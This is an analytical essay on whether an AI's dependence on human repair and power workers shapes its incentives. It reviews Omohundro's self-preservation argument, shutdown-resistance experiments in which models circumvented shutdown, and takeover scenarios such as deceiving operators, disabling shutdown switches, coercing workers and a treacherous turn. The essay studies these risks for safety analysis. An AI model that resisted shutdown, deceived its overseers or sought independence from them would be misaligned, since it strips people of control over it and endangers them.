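# Does an AI that needs people for repair and power have different incentives toward them?

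## What it means for an AI to depend on people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computers, and people build those computers, supply them with electricity, cool them and replace the parts that fail. Without this work, an AI system would eventually stop running. The question of whether that need gives the system a reason to treat people well is older than computing. The English writer Samuel Butler raised it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius.

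Butler expected machines to become the dominant race on earth, and people to become to them what horses and dogs are to people. He thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because they would depend on people much as people depend on animals. Machines would need people to help them reproduce, feed and recover from sickness, and to bury dead machines or turn them into new ones. He reasoned that if every animal in Great Britain except man died and all foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be terrible, and that machines without people would be at least as badly off.

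Butler himself thought the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without people, and that people would help bring this about because it was in their interest. The modern counterpart is what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep running and growing if every human were gone. Butler compared the kindness he expected from machines to a farmer's treatment of livestock, and his letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. His 1872 novel *Erewhon* weakens the claim. In it there is only "reason to hope" that the machines will treat people kindly, they will rule "with a rod of iron", and the fictional writer who reports this view calls such a future dishonourable.

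Suppose two AI systems have the same goals and abilities, but only one needs people to keep its hardware working. Does that need give the dependent system different reasons for how it acts toward people? If so, are they reasons to treat people well, to control them, or to stop needing them? An AI may rely on people without gaining anything by benefiting them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) makes this point in a formal test of Butler's conjecture, which inferred kindness directly from need.

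### Repair dependence and shutdown power

Repair dependence is an AI's need for people to power, maintain, repair or replace the hardware it runs on. It differs from shutdown power, which is people's ability to stop, replace or retrain the AI, though the same people often do the repairs and hold this power. For example, a technician who replaces a failed chip and an operator who can retire the model may work for the same company. An AI with a goal to pursue has a reason to keep the technician alive, at work and willing to help, because losing the technician would set it back. It also has a reason to satisfy the operator, but equally a reason to deceive the operator or take away the operator's power, because losing the operator would remove a threat.

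Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, draws a similar line in a bargaining model. The number θ, between 0 and 1, measures the AI's independence. It is the fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps when people receive too little to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure, so dependence is 1 − θ. (This is broader than repair, since it takes in everything people supply.) A separate number, γ, measures the damage people can do to the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. Write κ for that maximum. An AI that cares nothing for people then gets

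κ(θ − γ)

if the two sides fail to agree. The κθ part is its fallback, meaning what it could still achieve if people stopped supplying and repairing it.

In that formula, a low θ and a high γ have the same effect, because each leaves the AI worse off without a deal. They differ once the AI can act against the people themselves, because getting rid of everyone able to damage it would eliminate γ but would not raise θ.

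It also matters whether the AI needs people in general or a particular person or firm. Suppose an AI runs in data centres owned by three companies. It needs technicians to repair its hardware, but it can do without any one of the companies. If one company's technicians refuse to work, the AI loses some capacity, which the other two companies may make up. The technicians at all three could stop it, but only by acting together. So a general need for human labour gives little bargaining power to an individual the AI can replace, and no protection to people whose work doesn't help keep the hardware running.

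One operator with the right credentials may be able to shut down a model that hundreds of people in many trades keep running.

### Omohundro's argument for self-preservation

None of this matters to an AI unless it makes some difference to the AI whether it keeps running. The standard argument that it would comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used a chess-playing robot as his example, chosen because its goal looks harmless. In the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, the steps are short enough to set out in full:

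1. An intelligent system is one that has some goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it. What the goal is, and how engineers built the system, make no difference.
2. The system can predict, at least roughly, what will follow from its actions, and it ranks the possible futures by how well each one serves the goal. Economists call such a ranking, expressed in numbers, a utility function.
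3. A robot that someone has turned off or destroyed plays no more chess. Futures of that kind therefore rank very low.
4. The system chooses actions that lead to higher-ranking futures, so it acts to prevent anyone from turning it off or destroying it.

In this argument, self-preservation is an instrumental goal, meaning that an agent pursues it because it helps with its other goals. Nobody has to program the robot to preserve itself or to fear death. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) makes the same point about the later version of the argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general pattern, in which many different final goals lead to the same few intermediate ones.

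A little algebra shows what the argument rests on. Let V_on be how much of its goal the system expects to achieve if it keeps running, and V_off how much it expects if it stops. Suppose some precaution raises its chance of continuing by Δp and costs it c, measured in the same units. The precaution is worth taking when

Δp × (V_on − V_off) > c.

A system's incentive to keep running depends on the gap between V_on and V_off, which can be zero. For example, a system whose goal ends at midnight gains nothing by running after that. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* states the usual premise that a sufficiently advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. But if a more capable successor with the same goals is ready to take over, the gap is negative, because the older system would serve those goals better by letting itself be replaced.

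Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, accepts that losing one copy of a system matters less when many are running. He adds that each copy would still usually protect itself, since it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. A system that is stored as files and runs on thousands of chips loses little when one chip burns out, but it still depends on people to maintain its hardware as a whole.

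The argument also assumes that the system has consistent preferences and acts on them. Omohundro gave a reason to expect this. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources, and he expected a system able to rewrite itself to remove such faults. His forecast is about very capable, self-improving machines, so it applies less to a system that has not reached that stage.

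The most contested assumption concerns what other goals the system has. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because they are present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and nothing in the chess robot's goal counts against killing the man who wants to unplug it. The version in Scientific American has a robot whose *sole* directive is to fetch coffee. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an artificial agent may have a broad set of goals, which could include respect for human preferences. Staying on may serve one goal while resisting a shutdown request damages another, so we can't conclude that the agent would resist without knowing its goals and their weights. This seems a fair criticism of moving quickly from "useful for almost any goal" to "likely in almost any AI". It doesn't change the chess robot example, where no other goal is present, and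 Omohundro's own wording allows for goals that counteract the drives. People still disagree about how strong those other goals will be in systems that are actually built.

In Omohundro's example, too, nobody repairs the robot. In the 2013 version, if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot acquires the subgoal of stopping him permanently. Suppose the same man also replaces its worn motors. In this invented case, he has a 20% chance of unplugging the robot this year, and the robot has a 5% chance of a fatal breakdown while he maintains it. If the two risks are independent, its chance of lasting the year is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. Without him nobody unplugs it, but if its chance of a fatal breakdown rises to 90%, its chance of lasting the year drops to 10%, so it does better with him alive. If a second robot can do the repairs and hold the breakdown risk to 10%, the first robot's chance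 of lasting the year without him is 90%, and it no longer has this reason to spare him. Even when it needs him, the robot would do better still if he went on replacing motors but could no longer unplug it.

### Three senses of "incentive"

"Incentive" here means what a planning agent, such as Omohundro's robot, would calculate to be in the interest of its goals. Saying that an AI "wants" something need not imply that it has feelings. Mohseni, for example, uses preferences as a summary of what AI systems reliably do and makes no claim about their inner states.

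Training can produce similar behaviour without any such calculation. A model that has learned from human writing may protect itself out of something like habit. *Existential Indifference* (2026) considers this the most likely explanation for the self-preservation seen in experiments so far, because the instinct to survive is so common in human writing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) puts more weight on self-preservation as a means to other goals, but it also describes people who deliberately give an AI a survival goal, some because they would welcome humanity's replacement and others because they want a more human-like companion.

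Habit and calculation are hard to tell apart from an AI's behavior alone. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. One added instruction would not obviously remove a settled aim of surviving, so a trained tendency to finish the task looks like the better explanation for GPT-5 and o3. But a model that planned its actions with the goal of following its instructions would have behaved much the same way.

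Selection among AI systems needs no calculation either. It works on populations, in which lineages (groups of AI copies that share a design or training recipe) spread or die out as developers copy, fund and deploy some systems and drop others. Lo and Zhao point out that systems whose behaviour helps them spread can become more common over successive generations without any intention to reproduce. Butler described a form of this in 1863, writing that usefulness to man had played the same role among machines as natural selection does among animals and plants. He still thought the process would end in the machines' supremacy.

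These senses of the word lead to different expectations about what happens when an AI no longer needs people. Suppose robots take over all the repair work. A planning AI that had looked after technicians only to get repairs would have no reason to continue once it recognised the change. An AI trained to be considerate could remain so after the need ended, until further training changed the habit. Selection would act more slowly, as lineages that used resources to help people became less common relative to lineages that did not, assuming that helping people no longer benefited them.

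### What "cooperation" can mean

People who hope that dependence will make AI cooperative may have quite different outcomes in mind. The most modest is that people stay alive and able to work. An AI that needs technicians to replace its chips has an incentive to keep them alive and able to work, but only as many as the repairs require. That incentive is also compatible with forced labour. Butler's letter already describes men "bound down as slaves" to tend the machines.

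An AI can depend on people without making them better off. Mohseni measures benefit against the position people were in before AI. In the model, a share x of all resources gives people a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have everything (x = 1) and s = 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. Suppose, with invented values, that AI raises s to 5 and that a 5% share is enough to keep human labour and institutions going. People then need a 20% share to be as well off as before. An AI that gives them 5% gets all the work it needs from them but leaves them with a payoff of about 0.22, roughly a third of what they had. To get the 20%, people need some way to hold out for more, or the AI has to care how they fare.

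Accepting people's authority is also a separate matter. Thorstad quotes the conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for a "corrigible" agent. Such an agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. Needing a technician's work gives an AI no evident reason to meet these conditions, and the robot that would rather keep its mechanic away from the plug has a reason to violate them. An AI could provide people with food, medicine and long lives while disabling every switch they could use to control it. Another could obey every shutdown request and still, while running, do a good deal of harm that its operators had ordered or failed to notice.

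## How far AI systems rely on people today, and for how long

If everyone who keeps AI systems running stopped work on the same day, a loss of power would stop an AI almost immediately, but the lack of new chips or raw materials might not affect it for years.

### Power and cooling

Apart from any on-site batteries and generators, an AI powered by the grid can run only as long as the grid does. How long a grid would last with nobody operating it depends partly on its power stations. A coal plant, unlike a wind farm, needs regular fuel deliveries, but a storm can bring down the lines from either. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, puts this kind of upkeep first among the things AI systems would have to do without human help, but she doesn't estimate how long the equipment would last untended.

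AI training also makes work for the people who run the grid. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of building its Llama 3 language models, describes tens of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the calculation) starting or pausing at the same moment. The data centre's power use could then jump or drop by tens of megawatts, which strained the grid. Higher midday temperatures also caused training speed to vary by 1–2% over the day.

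Cooling failures rarely interrupt training today. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) attributed only 2 of 678 unexpected interruptions in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs to system cooling. But people were looking after the cooling equipment, so we can infer little from this count about how the equipment would perform without them.

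### Replacing failed parts

Computer failures are much better documented. Over 54 days of the Llama 3 training run, on about 16,000 GPUs, the job stopped 466 times, and 419 of those stops were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including 220 caused by faulty GPUs and their high-bandwidth memory. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and automation handled the rest.

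The hardware still needed people, because the automation restarted the job on machines that still worked but couldn't fit a new chip. Salpekar and colleagues describe something similar in the 32,000-GPU job, which had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or a little under one per server per year. Software found many of the faulty servers and removed them from the job, but someone still had to repair them. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster with about 2,000 AI chips where jobs mostly recovered automatically, but machine repairs had to wait for outside servicing schedules.

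Salpekar and colleagues expect a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to have a failure every 18 minutes. If all the GPUs then have to wait 10 minutes for a restart, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, go to training. They propose dividing the cluster into groups so that a failure halts only one group. This cuts the delay to 3 minutes and raises useful training time to 80%, though failures are as common as before.

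Some faults require more diagnosis than physical repair. In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, including cases where a machine corrupted data without reporting a fault. Engineers traced them to seven machines in investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, the symptom was that 32 of the model's 2 trillion numbers had suddenly become enormous. An AI could plausibly take over this diagnosis before robots can take over the repairs, since most of the work is running tests and comparing results.

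How fast would a cluster shrink if nobody repaired it? If a constant share r of the working machines fails in each period, the share still working after n periods is (1 − r)ⁿ. Half of them have failed when

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − r).

Published failure rates vary widely. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of 2–5% a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says that targeting recurring faults cut the daily rate on a cluster of thousands of GPUs from 2% to 0.1%. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses an illustrative figure of one failure per GPU every 50,000 hours, or about six years. Putting these rates into the formula gives the following times.

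| Source of the rate | Failure rate | Years until half have failed |
|---|---|---|
| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*, early | 2% a day | 0.1 |
| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*, later | 0.1% a day | 1.9 |
| IBM, upper figure | 5% a month | 1.1 |
| IBM, lower figure | 2% a month | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI, illustrative | 1 per GPU in 50,000 hours | 4.0 |

The calculation assumes that no failed machine ever works again. Rebooting clears some faults, so this assumption makes the times too short. The calculation also assumes that machines don't fail more often as they age, which probably makes the times too long.

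The AI could keep running after losing half its machines, though, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and a copy can move to machines that still work. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs lost 5% of its remaining GPUs each month, and the model needed 100, the cluster would take about 11 years to shrink to that size, assuming power and cooling held. What an AI could do without people would therefore decline gradually as parts failed, but would drop to nothing if the power went out.

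### Data centres without technicians

Microsoft's Project Natick tested how servers perform when nobody can reach them. In spring 2018 it lowered a sealed steel container of 864 servers, filled with dry nitrogen, to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, and ran them remotely for two years. After raising the container in 2020, Microsoft reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth of the rate on land. TechRadar, whose totals differ slightly, reported that 6 of 855 servers failed underwater (0.7%) and 8 of 135 failed on land (5.9%). With so few failures, the true difference could be much larger or smaller than eightfold.

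The team's main hypothesis was that nitrogen corrodes components less than oxygen does and that nobody was there to bump them. If that is right, technicians on land cause some of the failures they repair.

But Natick still depended on people outside the container. It drew its power from Orkney's grid, and raising it took a barge, winches and a full day. Microsoft's idea for such a "lights-out" data centre was to switch off the few servers that failed early and replace all the servers about every five years. The servers were also ordinary machines by today's standards. IBM's failure rate of 2–5% a month for AI hardware is roughly 8 to 20 times that of Microsoft's servers on land, although the two companies may not count failures in the same way. Microsoft has since ended the project. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* quotes the company as saying that it is interested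 in robots mainly for moving heavy servers and that it still needs people.

Meta is testing robots for repair work. Since June 2025, a pair of two-armed robots made by Watney Robotics has been handling cables in tests at Meta's data centre in Altoona, Iowa. In Ohio, Meta is testing wheeled robots that reseat components by taking them out and pushing them back in. tbreak, citing the magazine WIRED, reports that the machines are slower than technicians, struggle with cables on the floor, and need people to open doors. According to Techstrong IT, Meta has found robots unsuited for now to the extensive cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* is among the articles that repeat the most quoted figure from these trials, that robots could replace up to 80% of the human workload. That figure is one worker's estimate of what a cable-swapping robot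 could do if it worked.

Designers of data centres in orbit have to plan for robots from the start. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates about 70 part replacements a year per megawatt of capacity. If that rate held, a one-gigawatt installation would need about 70,000 a year. Robots would do the work, with people supervising or remotely controlling some of it, and would also rescue other robots that broke down. The paper lists robots with these abilities among the things engineers still have to develop, and its plan for gigawatt scale still includes repair facilities and technical staff.

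Even if robots took over all repairs in data centres, they would replace only a few of the people AI depends on. AI data centres typically employ 15 to 300 workers, according to an analysis in Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs*, and Meta expects about 1,000 permanent jobs at its huge Hyperion site in Louisiana. Most of the human work happens in power stations, chip plants, mines and the firms that supply them.

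### New chips and raw materials

Without new chips, a data centre can use up its spares and then run on fewer and fewer machines. Microsoft's five-year cycle is a rough guide to when replacing all the machines becomes worthwhile, though an owner may also replace working machines because better ones are on sale. In the supply chain Cotra describes, lithography machines etch the chips onto silicon wafers, other plants make the wafers, and the silicon comes from very pure quartz that only specialised mines produce. A halt in mining would affect the AI last, after the factories had used up their stocks.

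In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) tried to estimate how long AI would need to learn to do all this unaided. He listed 21 technologies, including self-repair, energy supply and self-replication, and had language models rate the difficulty of each from 1 (solvable within a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). He concluded that full independence from humans would probably take over 100 years at the current level of technology. This is weak evidence, because one of the models had a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, and a second run with Google's Gemini, unlike the others, rated the technologies as harder to achieve with human help than without it. Yamakawa also warns against trusting the ratings much.

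### The debate over self-sufficient AI

Cotra's term "self-sufficient AI" covers this whole chain, because the AI systems would have to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely with no people alive. Surviving for a while on existing hardware would not be enough, nor would being able to run power stations while people still ran them all. She is interested in this milestone partly because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. In January 2026, she thought AI systems might reach it within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

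Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this is far too soon. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee in the magazine Asterisk, sets out their reasons. Lee gives less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. But according to Cotra, he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary *cognitive* abilities within ten years. Most of their disagreement is about the physical world.

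Lee's general reason is that robots take longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the debate, he reported on small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere, but they still haven't. He also doubts that today's humanoid robots can match human hands, which have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to collect training data on touch. The usual reply is that other sensors could make up for this, as lidar does for self-driving cars. Cotra suspects that robots' "brains" limit them more than their bodies do, and she wonders whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. Lee allows that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's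 machines with bigger knobs.

Cotra and Lee also differ over how many robots it would take. Cotra speaks of millions of bodies, and Lee of 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. This difference matters less than whether production has started doubling every year. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and kept doubling their annual output, they would have made about 20 million after 10 years, more than 100 million after 13 and more than a billion after 16. Cotra points out that they can't agree on whether such a trend has started because they don't agree that existing humanoid robots are good enough to count.

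Lee's point about repair is harder to answer with a growth curve. He imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it must return to the factory. In a world without people, robots would have to do the repairs too. If every hour a robot works requires r hours of robot labour on repairs, the share of the robots' working time left for anything else is 1 − r. With invented numbers, a robot that runs for 40 hours between breakdowns and takes 10 hours of robot labour to fix leaves 75% of the fleet's working time for other tasks. If the fix takes 40 hours, repairs take up all of that time, however many robots there are.

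Lee thinks chip plants depend on thousands of people in Taiwan who know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra has two answers. First, companies would find it profitable to train AI systems to do this work, since the chip maker TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Second, a generally intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first answer is less convincing for the thousands of obscure inputs further up the supply chain, where there is less money in automating any one task. For those, she relies on general-purpose robots that can learn new tasks.

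An AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine very capable systems directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines, and she doesn't think anyone can give this a very low probability. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find a way, but that developing it might take decades. He expects specialised machines to spread first, such as robots bolted to a factory floor, which need people to bring them parts and repair them.

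Meta's findings so far look more like what Lee describes, with robots doing part of a technician's job and people opening the doors. But those trials are recent, and Cotra's forecast depends on AI improving a great deal in the meantime. Lee and Cotra both say that much the same evidence would change their minds, including how capable humanoid robots become and how many of them factories produce. Lee would also watch the robots' cost and how easy they are to repair.

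### Needing people's hands but not their knowledge

AI systems' dependence on people can decline a long way before it ends. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three points in that decline. Let L_people be the share of a sector's output that would be lost if people stopped working in it, and L_AI the share that would be lost if the AI systems stopped.

- Adequacy is the point at which L_people first falls below 100%, so that machines can produce something, however little, on their own.
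- Parity is the point at which L_AI first exceeds L_people.
- Supremacy is the point at which L_people first falls below zero, because the sector would produce more without people. Chess is already like this.

Farming has not reached even the first point. Taking away the machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90%, but without people to drive the tractors there would be no harvest at all.

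Cotra applies the scheme separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, power and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. She thinks research is close to adequacy, although she expects today's AI agents would get stuck within weeks on their own. She guesses that research will reach adequacy in the next couple of years, parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. Production would follow as companies built enough robots and put AI in charge of them. For production, 1 − L_people is close to θ, Mohseni's measure of an AI's independence. Its value depends on the period considered, since an AI running on existing hardware could do well for a month but not indefinitely.

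Lee expects robots to do 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs and employers to keep hiring people for the rest. If the last 1% is essential, L_people is still 100%, and an AI that relied on this work would depend on people as much as before, though for far fewer hours of labour.

Those hours may not require much skill. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency, in which people wearing head cameras and earpieces do unskilled physical work while an AI tells them what to do. Lee thought this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. During that time, AI would still depend on human bodies but no longer on human expertise. Each worker would be easier to replace, even if the total need for labour stayed the same, because almost anyone who can use basic tools could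 follow the instructions, while few people could take over from the only engineer who understands a certain machine in a chip plant.

Cotra suggested that a thousand people, or perhaps thousands, might be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots. Lee first guessed tens of millions, and later said he didn't know whether the answer was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He argued that the people can't all live in one place, because somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when the robot there gets stuck, and somebody else has to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a building to connect a cable. He added that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

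Cotra guessed that AI systems currently need tens of millions of people to keep them running, and Lee agreed, though neither had a count. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of work involved, find out how many people it needs, and track that number as it falls. Her reason is that if only a few thousand or a few hundred people were needed, a small group acting under threat or out of sympathy with the AI could supply all the labour it still required.

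## What a planning AI would want from the people who repair it

If an AI plans ahead and needs people to keep its hardware working, it has an obvious reason not to kill them all. The argument has four steps:

1. The AI has goals that it can achieve only by running for a long time.
2. It can't run for long unless people supply its power, repair its machines and make new ones.
3. If it killed those people, it would stop running before it had achieved its goals.
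4. It therefore has an instrumental reason not to kill them.

This can be called the restraint argument. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, made it in a blog post answering the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looked at least as deadly as everyone on earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict, because an AI that killed everyone would have nobody left to run the power stations or make spare parts, and so would kill itself too. The project put the working life of GPUs at about five to seven years and, like Lee, stressed how much of the knowledge needed to make new ones is unwritten.

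People disagree about how long an AI could last without people. It would inherit every chip, battery and spare part they had made. It could shut down most of its machines in an orderly way, keep one well-stocked site running and use the time to learn what it didn't yet know. A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that the post overstated the AI's difficulties because it never tried to solve them from the AI's side. The commenter accepted that the AI would need people for some time and thought the interesting question was how long.

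An AI that killed everyone could keep running for a while on what people left behind. It would survive only if, in that time, it learned to do everything they had done. So an AI could be dangerous before it was self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, provided it would become self-sufficient in time. If Lee is right that even the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, the AI probably couldn't learn fast enough. It would need less time if it already controlled capable robots. It would have more time if it could redesign itself to run on far fewer chips, and an AI able to kill everyone might well be good at that kind of research.

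### RAND's study of extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found the same dependence while studying a different question. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician examined whether and how an AI could kill every human being with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate global warming, but not whether it would try.

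Michael Vermeer, who led the project, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. To cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that as its objective, control physical systems such as chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people to support it. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail.

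An AI that used a disease to exterminate humanity would need to keep running without people, because the disease would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would have to reach and kill survivors in isolated communities after the pandemic had killed most of the workers who kept it running. By then, according to a passage of the RAND report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down". The RAND team still could not rule out extinction by disease.

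This supports the claim that AI systems need people to keep running. It is much weaker evidence that people are safe, because an AI can take control of a society without killing everyone in it. The Netherlands surrendered to Germany in May 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could keep the workers it needed at their jobs, have them build robots, and decide later what to do with everyone. For an AI that depends on people, this plan is also more sensible than killing everyone first, because there would always be someone to maintain it.

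### Who the AI would spare, and on what terms

If AI systems need tens of millions of people, as Cotra and Lee guessed, the restraint argument applies directly to only a small part of humanity. Even 80 million people would be about 1% of the world's population, though these workers also rely on farmers, doctors and many others. The AI systems' need for workers would give little protection to a retired couple in a country with no mines or chip plants.

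An AI's ignorance of its supply chain might protect some of the people it thinks it doesn't need. If it killed them, it could easily lose the only supplier of some obscure chemical, and the survivors might stop working or fight back. A cautious AI would therefore have reasons to spare many more people than it strictly needs, but these reasons become weaker as it learns more about the supply chain and its workers become easier to replace.

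The argument also leaves open how the AI would get people to work. It could pay them, deceive them or threaten them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, considers a rogue AI that still needs human labour because robots aren't good enough yet. Such an AI could covertly influence political leaders and public opinion, pay individuals or companies to do tasks for it, or hack critical infrastructure. Lacking a body would limit it less than one might expect, because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the head of an organisation could already do the whole job remotely.

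In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities are working together to overthrow humanity. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies would be vulnerable because most of their servers would be in a few places, which people could attack or shut down. So they would want property of their own where people couldn't do this.

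AIs could recruit people to rent land and servers for them, so that the property officially belonged to humans. Karnofsky thinks they might do this through manipulation, blackmail, or a sincere promise to treat their helpers better once the AIs were in charge. They might also stay on a company's own servers and pretend to still be doing the company's work.

In that last case, the company's technicians would go on replacing failed parts without knowing that anything had changed. The AI wouldn't have to offer them anything, because the company would still be paying their wages. AI Impacts argues that because people with the relevant skills live all over the world, enslaving or perfectly persuading all of them would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group. That seems right if the AI has to win them over, but a miner who already digs quartz for a living doesn't need persuading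 to continue.

An AI might have practical reasons to pay skilled workers properly and keep them reasonably content. An engineer working under threat can hide a fault or leave out a detail that makes a repair last, and an AI that lacks the engineer's knowledge may not notice. This reason is weaker for unskilled workers with head cameras and earpieces, since the AI could watch each step and would know what the result should look like.

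### Goals that don't require the AI to last

Some goals don't require an AI to outlive its existing hardware. For example, an AI whose only goal was to minimise future carbon emissions by humans would achieve it completely by killing everyone. It would lose nothing by shutting down afterwards, so needing people for repairs would give it no reason to spare them.

AI Impacts accepts that its argument works only for an AI with long-term goals, but adds that an AI without them would also have less reason to seize power and resources. This is a good answer for most short-term goals, because taking over the world is a slow and risky way to finish a modest task. It doesn't apply to the emissions example, where killing people achieves the goal directly. AI Impacts also mentions that some people kill others and then themselves, so intelligence alone doesn't rule out such behaviour.

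An AI could also start a process that would continue without it. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, could leave nowhere on earth fit for human life. These gases persist for hundreds or thousands of years. An AI that wanted human extinction would have to keep running until it had released enough of them, but not necessarily much longer. So RAND's requirement that the AI survive without people seems less strict for global warming than for disease.

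### The reason to stop needing people

According to the restraint argument, an AI has reason not to destroy its repair workers while it needs them. But one can also argue from the same premises that it would be better off not needing them. Anyone who can withhold electricity or spare parts can stop the AI, so an AI that must keep running has a reason either to gain control over its suppliers or to depend on them less.

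Less drastic measures could reduce the danger without ending the dependence. An AI could stockpile chips, or spread its copies across several countries so that no single government could cut them all off. It might favour political arrangements that let it deal with one authority instead of dozens. Sensible companies take similar precautions with their suppliers, and many data centres already have backup generators, so stockpiling spare parts is poor evidence that an AI is plotting against people.

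Bengio and colleagues add that an AI with a strong self-preservation goal might find it rational to stop depending on people altogether and then prevent them from turning it off. In the extreme case, it would eliminate them to remove the threat permanently. Such an AI therefore has a reason to spare people while it depends on them, but also a reason to end that dependence.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows that while an AI is useful to people but not clever or powerful enough to disempower them, both sides could gain from an agreement, as people do from agreements with each other. According to the paper, the agreement would last only until the AI could take over. Agreements tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and a sufficiently capable AI might be sure it would win.

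An AI planning to break a deal would have good reason to hide its plan. "Treacherous turn", Bostrom's term, is the usual name for the moment when an AI that has pretended to share people's aims becomes strong enough to act on its real ones. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a well-planned coup. A dependent AI that is waiting to break the deal and one that wants to help would both look after their technicians, so years of good treatment wouldn't show which kind people had.

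### When trade pays better than force

Some writers have hoped that gains from trade would keep a powerful AI peaceful, or that it would leave people alone because it could find enough resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to find out which assumptions these hopes depend on.

The model divides the universe into n regions, each in some state sᵢ. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, drawing on a shared pool of resources, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility function is a sum over the regions:

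U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

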